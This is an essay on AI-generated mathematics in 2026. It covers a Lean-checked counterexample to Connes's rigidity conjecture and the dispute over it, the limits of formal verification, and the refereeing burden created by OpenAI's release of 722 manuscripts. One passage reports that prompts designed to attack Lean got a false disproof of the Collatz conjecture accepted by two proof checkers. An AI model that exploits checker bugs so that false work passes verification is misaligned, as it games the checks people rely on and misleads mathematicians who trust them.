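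For a countable group, the restriction is harmless, but someone has to know to make the short argument that shows this. The group moves any one vector to only countably many places, so the space spanned by the resulting vectors has a copy in the group's own universe. If some larger space contained a barely moved vector but no fixed one, the copy would too, and the group would fail the restricted definition as well.

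Results about computation depend on how the file defines a computer. The statement on the closest vector problem uses its own definitions of Turing machines and of NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. If the definition of NP were wrong, the theorem would not show that the problem is hard in the usual sense.

In the sixth category, the formal statement includes the right condition and Lean accepts that the constructed object meets it, but someone doubts that the supporting argument applies to the intended object. The dispute over Connes's conjecture is the example.

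### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

Every group has a von Neumann algebra, an algebra of operators (in effect, infinite matrices) built from its multiplication. Different groups can have the same algebra, but in 1982 Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen to a group that has property (T) and is ICC, short for infinite conjugacy classes. A group is ICC if it is infinite and every element g except the identity has infinitely many different conjugates x⁻¹gx.

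Two different groups can have the same algebra. Take the binary numbers 00, 01, 10 and 11. If we add them with carries and drop any third digit, 01 + 01 = 10, and it takes four copies of 01 to get back to 00. If we add them without carries, any number plus itself is 00. These groups are different, but the algebra of each consists of the functions on the four numbers, and it doesn't depend on how we add them.

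OpenAI's counterexample uses an infinite version of this difference. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity*, explains that the counterexample combines each kind of addition with the same larger group, which has no elements of finite order except the identity. Only the group built from addition with carries has elements of order four, so the two groups differ, but their algebras are the same.

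Within a day of the announcement, someone published a critique claiming to have traced the whole Lean development and found that the groups were not ICC, which would mean they were not counterexamples. According to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. Others questioned its origin, because the institution it named seemed to exist only as a website and the text looked machine-generated. Some people asked language models who was right and accepted the answer.

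OpenAI's formal statement explicitly includes the ICC condition, with the standard definition. The critique's objection was that the lemmas used to prove this condition suited one way of combining groups but not the way used in the construction.

For this theorem, the statement alone seems enough to settle such an objection, although Kallel and El Louadi think a reader cannot settle one that way. Any two groups with the required properties refute Connes's conjecture, however they were built. Lean accepted the proof that OpenAI's groups have those properties, so if the definitions are right, the lemmas must have applied to these groups.

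By 13 September the critique had reached version 17, whose abstract theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. The abstract described two separate failures in the construction, offered Lean proofs of both with no errors and no "sorry", and concluded that the conjecture remained open. But two Lean proofs cannot establish opposite facts about the same groups unless Lean's logic is inconsistent, so the critique's theorems must concern something other than the groups in OpenAI's theorem. A reader has to compare the statements to find the difference, because Lean checks only that each proof establishes its own statement.

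In *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) had noticed the previous December that outsiders, including some cranks, were starting to use Lean to show that their proofs were correct. Professional mathematicians were also having AI translate their arguments into Lean, sometimes without knowing the language well.

No public retraction seems to have ended the dispute, but other evidence has settled the mathematical question. Zhou had drafted a different counterexample by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement, and also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC with property (T). *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, another paper, hosted by Anthropic, gives two explicit groups. According to thezvi, Connes's conjecture was also among the five problems that Claude Fable solved in Levent Alpöge's test. These counterexamples do not depend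 on the construction that the critique attacked, though they are not independent of AI, since Zhou's came mainly from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a system of several agents.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 10 September 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of the ten results. It found no confirmed error in any main theorem, although only one of the assessments covered the Connes result. It also noted that Zhou has a pair of groups, while OpenAI has an infinite family. A single pair could not answer Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many ICC groups with property (T) can share an algebra. MathWorld credits OpenAI's family with showing that infinitely many can.

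The audit also describes a withdrawn objection to the result on quantum games. In the paper's formula, a bar over a symbol meant that a player's attempt had failed. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which changed the chance of failure into the chance of success. A reviewer then objected to the altered formula, which was indeed flawed but did not appear in the paper.

### Whether software could check the meaning

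Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can ever prove a formal statement faithful to the informal question. To compare the two, a program needs a formal version of the question, and someone then has to decide whether that version is faithful, which is the same problem. They take the argument from James Fetzer, who made a similar point in 1988 about computer programs and the machines that run them. Proofs relate formal objects to one another, so someone must eventually judge, without a proof, that a formula means what people have in mind.

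This argument rules out a formal proof of fidelity, but it doesn't show that only a person can judge fidelity. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), one model translated Lean statements literally into English and another compared the result with the original. This comparison revealed a missing change of scale that would have made one assumption empty and a theorem that had lost part of its conclusion, both of which the researchers corrected. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) also used an AI auditor to look for subtle errors in the statements and their underlying definitions. The errors found this way don't show how many the models missed, and measuring that requires human experts.

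People can also make mistakes less likely, even if they can't rule them out. Four methods are common, and they work best together.

Shared libraries let many people test the same definition. If Mathlib counted 1 as a prime, for example, standard theorems would fail and someone would soon notice. Lean has a public leaderboard for formalization. Its organizers review each new problem and prefer those that mostly use Mathlib's definitions, with perhaps a page of extra material. De Moura, who created Lean, finds formal mathematics easier to read than typeset papers, partly because a reader can click through to each definition.

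Independent formalizations help because two teams are less likely to make the same mistake. However, a proof that their statements are equivalent can be uninformative. Both versions of the theorem about squares are true, and any two true statements are logically equivalent, so Lean would accept a proof that each implies the other. The proof is informative only if it derives each statement from the other without proving either theorem from scratch. Two teams can also copy the same flaw from their source, as they might have done with the Erdős problem whose published wording left out a condition.

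Test lemmas are small facts that should hold if a definition is right. For primes, one could try to prove in Lean that 2 is prime and 1 is not, and the faulty definition would fail the second test. An unexpectedly easy proof also suggests that the formal statement may be wrong, as in the swapped version of the theorem about squares. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) mentions two automatic tools, one that compares a new statement with a reference version and one that tests the new statement's consequences.

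Separate statement files, like those in the August release, let readers find the theorem without searching through the proofs. A program called Comparator confirms that the proof establishes exactly the theorem in the statement file, but it can't confirm that this theorem correctly states Connes's conjecture.

### Lean as an authority

Many mathematicians and journalists now treat a Lean check as settling whether a theorem is true. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness". Yuen had not yet digested OpenAI's proof about quantum games, but he presumed it was correct, partly because a Lean version existed.

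Kevin Buzzard took up Lean about nine years ago, after he stopped trusting many mathematicians on technical details. His post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* describes how Boris Alexeev of OpenAI steered ChatGPT to a complete Lean proof of the unit distance counterexample in June 2026, assuming only the usual axioms. In 2025, Buzzard had thought it was a fantasy to formalize global class field theory, a large body of number theory with no short proofs. The June result changed his view of what was possible.

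Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, also believes results that Lean has checked, but calls doing so "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he does not know such a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He objects to companies calling problems solved on the day they release the proofs, before other mathematicians have had a chance to look at them.

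Friedman thinks of a proof as a conversation between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean works very well as the sceptic, but a person learns something by taking that role. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon sees why that is impossible. A reader doesn't learn this way from a message that the file has compiled.

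Lean is an unusual authority because anyone with a suitable computer can repeat its check, whereas nobody can repeat a referee's private judgement. By Friedman's much stricter standard for knowledge, nobody yet knows that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

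## The human work needed when results arrive by the hundred

Benjamin Friedman was writing about OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026, which put 722 manuscripts online claiming full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Studying a single proof until it is convincing can take weeks, so no one could meet Friedman's standard for more than a few of the manuscripts. Mathematicians had to decide which ones to read, and some asked whether OpenAI should have published them this way.

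### What OpenAI released

*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a selection on Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in theoretical computer science, including the faster method for multiplying matrices, and 50 in combinatorics. One of the combinatorics papers argues that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points exactly 1 apart have different colours. Seven are known to be enough, so the minimum would be six or seven.

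In his essay for Proofs and Prompts, Friedman calls it highly unusual that each paper names only "OpenAI" as its author. Readers therefore cannot use an author's record to decide what to read more carefully. OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction that the manuscripts were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) write that 162 of the papers, or 22%, had Lean proofs. That left 560 prose proofs for people to check, although OpenAI promised to add more Lean files as it obtained them.

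OpenAI made the first withdrawals within a day of the release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company removed three papers on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. One of the three was dated 18 September, so the mistake had apparently gone unnoticed at the company for more than two weeks.

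There seems to be no public count of how many manuscripts anyone has read closely, so these three withdrawals do not imply an error rate of 0.4%. If readers had checked only 60 manuscripts by the time of the withdrawals, the error rate among those would be 5%. The clearest confirmations are for results that many people wanted to understand, such as the matrix method that Shpilka rewrote. Most of the other papers have probably had far fewer readers.

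### How fast results and judgements arrive

Two rates determine whether unread work piles up:

- results per month = research budget / cost per result
- judgements per month = expert hours available / hours per judgement

If the first is larger than the second, the backlog grows. Cheaper computing raises the first rate and does nothing for the second.

The rate at which results arrived rose quickly in 2026. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that training of the company's new model began on 28 August and that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems by 21 September. If all 722 manuscripts came from this model, it produced them in at most 39 days, or more than 18 a day. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, so people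 did little to steer the model.

The cost per result is harder to estimate. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the ten August results would cost roughly $2,000, or $200 each. This seems to leave out problems the model failed to solve. In October, the model attempted about 4,000 problems and produced 372 groups of results. If each problem cost about $200 to attempt, whether or not it was solved, the cost would be nearer $2,000 per group.

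Suppose a company spends $1 million on 500 results, at $2,000 each, and an expert needs 12 hours to judge each one. The judging would take 6,000 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $600,000. So DeMillo and Lipton exaggerate when they put the marginal cost of producing an argument at "exactly zero", and a company that can afford the computing can probably afford to pay readers too. But if the cost per result falls to $200, the same $1 million buys 5,000 results, which would take 60,000 hours to judge. Specialists in subjects such as von Neumann algebras also can't be trained quickly, however much a company is willing to pay.

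### A rough estimate of the reading

The figure of 12 hours per solution comes from First Proof's June test, in which 30 referees spent two days on 39 solutions. That is 60 referee-days, or about 1.5 eight-hour days per solution. At the same rate, refereeing OpenAI's 722 manuscripts would take about 1,100 days, or roughly five years of full-time work for one person.

The figure depends heavily on what counts as reading the release. First Proof got two or three reports on each solution. Many of OpenAI's manuscripts belong to groups that may share much of their argument. A Lean proof, such as the August file on Connes's conjecture, can reduce the reading to the formal statement, which the table lists as half a day's work.

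| What people read | Referee-days |
|---|---|
| All 722 manuscripts, with two or three reports on each | 1,110 |
| The same, but only the formal statement for the 162 with Lean proofs | 940 |
| One manuscript from each of the 372 groups, with two or three reports | 570 |
| All 722, with one report on each | 370 to 560 |
| Only the formal statement for all 722, if every one had a Lean proof | 360 |

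The existing Lean proofs therefore save about 15% of the work. Formalizing everything would save about two-thirds, but readers would still have to find out whether each result was new and whose ideas it used.

All these figures could be too low. First Proof's referees had short human proofs to compare with, but referees of solutions to open problems have no reference solution. The estimate also covers only verdicts, not rewriting the solutions to make them readable. One First Proof referee estimated that rewriting a single solution would take at least two days. At that rate, rewriting all 722 would add more than 1,400 days.

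Mathematicians could referee a single release of this size if 1,100 of them each spent one day on it and the right specialists volunteered. But if 18 or 19 manuscripts arrived every day, keeping up would take about 28 referees working every day of the year, and more as computing got cheaper.

### Whether the release was pollution

In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that a theorem becomes accepted through a social process in which other people read the proof, criticize it, simplify it and use it elsewhere. In November 2026, DeMillo and Lipton applied this argument to OpenAI's release, which they called "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem". They think the company expects mathematicians to sort through its output as unpaid moderators, and that an unreadable machine proof doesn't function as a proof.

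Part of DeMillo and Lipton's case is a fear that nobody will test the definitions in unread machine proofs against counterexamples, as mathematicians did with Euler's formula. The formula for solids with flat faces is V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F count the corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a square picture frame with mitred joints gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, and a cube with a smaller cubic hole sealed inside it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Euler had not excluded such shapes, and mathematicians argued over counterexamples for about a century before they settled which solids the formula covers. The risk of untested definitions is a good reason to read formal statements, but not to dismiss a proof whose statement specialists have examined.

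Their argument about trust is weaker. They think anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust, among other things, the language model's reasoning, but Lean's kernel checks the finished proof regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

DeMillo and Lipton are right that proof checkers can fail. By their account, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture in 2026, and a separate checker called Nanoda missed the error too. (The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding 1 when it is odd.) Checkers written by different programmers can therefore share a weakness. But DeMillo and Lipton link these failures to prompts designed to attack Lean, so the failures are poor evidence that ordinary machine proofs exploit such bugs.

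They also describe OpenAI as withdrawing papers "quietly", although the company announced the three October withdrawals and gave the reason. Mathematicians did extract usable ideas from at least some of the release, as Shpilka's exposition shows. DeMillo and Lipton would count that as part of the social process, since they accept that a machine's insight can become mathematics once people have extracted and criticized it. They object to treating the release itself as the achievement.

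DeMillo and Lipton cite Terence Tao's worry that publishing undigested solutions "contaminates" a subject, because people stop looking for more illuminating routes to a result that already counts as solved. This could happen even if mathematicians ignore a repository of such solutions. Nobody seems to have measured how often it happens, but more reading would not prevent it.

Other critics objected to OpenAI's decision to run the model on open problems at all. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complains that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own advisers, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of nine researchers including Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Melanie Matchett Wood. OpenAI had approached some of them about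 an external advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group, which takes no payment and has no power over the company's decisions.

According to the association, the group began its first statement by advising AI companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models. In its announcement, OpenAI credits the group with shaping how it released the results, but it also calls continued testing of internal models on mathematics important, so it seems to have rejected the advice on testing.

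The declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* puts understanding above the number of problems solved. OpenAI's advisers took a similar view, calling publication "the beginning, not the completion" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

Some people, however, can use a reliable answer without reading it. Fortnow accepted the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis before checking it, and a researcher choosing a problem has good reason to do the same. The October release includes algorithms for scheduling and for comparing strings of text. A programmer who used one would need its guarantee to be true, but would not need to follow the proof. DeMillo and Lipton give little weight to such uses. They point out that a theorem of the form "if the conjecture holds, then…" stays valid whether or not the conjecture is true. But anyone who wants to apply the conclusion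 has to know whether the conjecture holds.

### Attempts to slow the flow or share the work

On 1 October, five days before OpenAI's release, the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the limit a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance.

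At two papers a month, one submitter would need 30 years to post 722. OpenAI used GitHub, where the limit doesn't apply. Times Higher Education reported in November that submissions to the server still rose in October, to a record 42,152. They might have risen further without the limit. But a limit on each person cannot stop growth in the number of people submitting, and it applies equally to careful and careless papers.

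In *ProofForum*, Marco Trombetti (2026), a mathematician in Naples, proposed a public site where readers could share the work of checking AI-generated proofs. They would report gaps, earlier proofs and simplifications, so that confidence in a result builds up in public. The site would also record who generated a proof, who verified it and who made it understandable, since these roles deserve different kinds of credit. A record of failed attempts could keep research groups from repeating the same search and their colleagues from judging the same argument twice.

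Trombetti tested the idea by posting AI-generated solutions to problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory, without checking every detail. The difficulty is that someone still has to read each paper. He had no results to report when he introduced the site in September.

Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) announced a more specific effort on 24 October. In *oai-math-revised*, they invited students, professors and enthusiasts to improve OpenAI's October papers, which they found hard to understand and sometimes short of citations. They also asked for volunteers to review the revisions in each field. The revisions could save later readers from each having to work out the same obscure passages, but it was too early to tell how many people would take part.

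Disclosure can help readers decide where to begin, but it does not reduce the time it takes to check each argument. OpenAI published the number of problems it had tried, estimates of the computing it used, and ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It also set out procedures for revising and citing the papers. Most of the 4,000 problems did not lead to a published result, and knowing this helps readers put the successes in proportion. Labels showing which papers have Lean proofs are more useful to a referee, because they identify the arguments that still need checking line by line.

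AI systems can screen proofs before experts read them. On research-level problems, the grader that Nie and colleagues built caught 62% of invalid proofs and wrongly rejected 5% of valid ones. If 10% of the 560 prose papers, or 56, are wrong, a screen with the same rates would flag about 35 of them, along with 25 correct papers. Experts could read those 60 first, in about 90 referee-days. If they picked 60 papers at random, they would expect to find only six wrong ones.

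The screen would leave about 500 papers, of which 21 would be wrong, with no indication of which ones. So when most of a collection is correct, a first reader is more useful for finding errors quickly than for reducing how much people have to read. These rates are illustrative, since a stronger grader might do better and proofs from a strong system may contain subtler errors.

OpenAI tried a different approach for its next release. *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, announced three discoveries and described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organize groups to study the results and advise on how to release them. Within two days, researchers posted simpler proofs of one of the discoveries, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

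This is encouraging, but the shepherds may not deserve the credit. The hypothesis was famous, and specialists would have studied its refutation anyway. An obscure result that interests only a few people would be a harder test. The company also had a much better chance of finding enough readers for three discoveries than it would have had for 372 groups of results.

DeMillo and Lipton want AI companies to do more of the work. They challenge the companies to choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society (AMS), and send someone to explain the result and answer questions. A company would then need someone who understood the result well enough to defend it, which would limit how many results it could present and give readers someone to ask. The talk would not certify the proof, because the AMS accepts all reasonable abstracts for contributed talks and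 an audience could not check a long argument during one.

### Who will do the reading

All of these schemes need a continuing supply of trained mathematicians. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions about AI and published the results in October 2026 as *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% of respondents thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

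Almost all respondents answered before 6 October, so the survey does not measure reactions to OpenAI's 722 manuscripts. It covered roughly the period of the company's August and September announcements, including the Navier–Stokes result. Respondents who reported a lower chance of staying had not necessarily decided to leave, and people worried about AI may have been more likely to respond.

If even a modest share of these researchers leave, fewer expert hours will be available while the number of results rises. The loss would probably show first in narrow fields, where First Proof already had to rely on the problems' authors to suggest referees.
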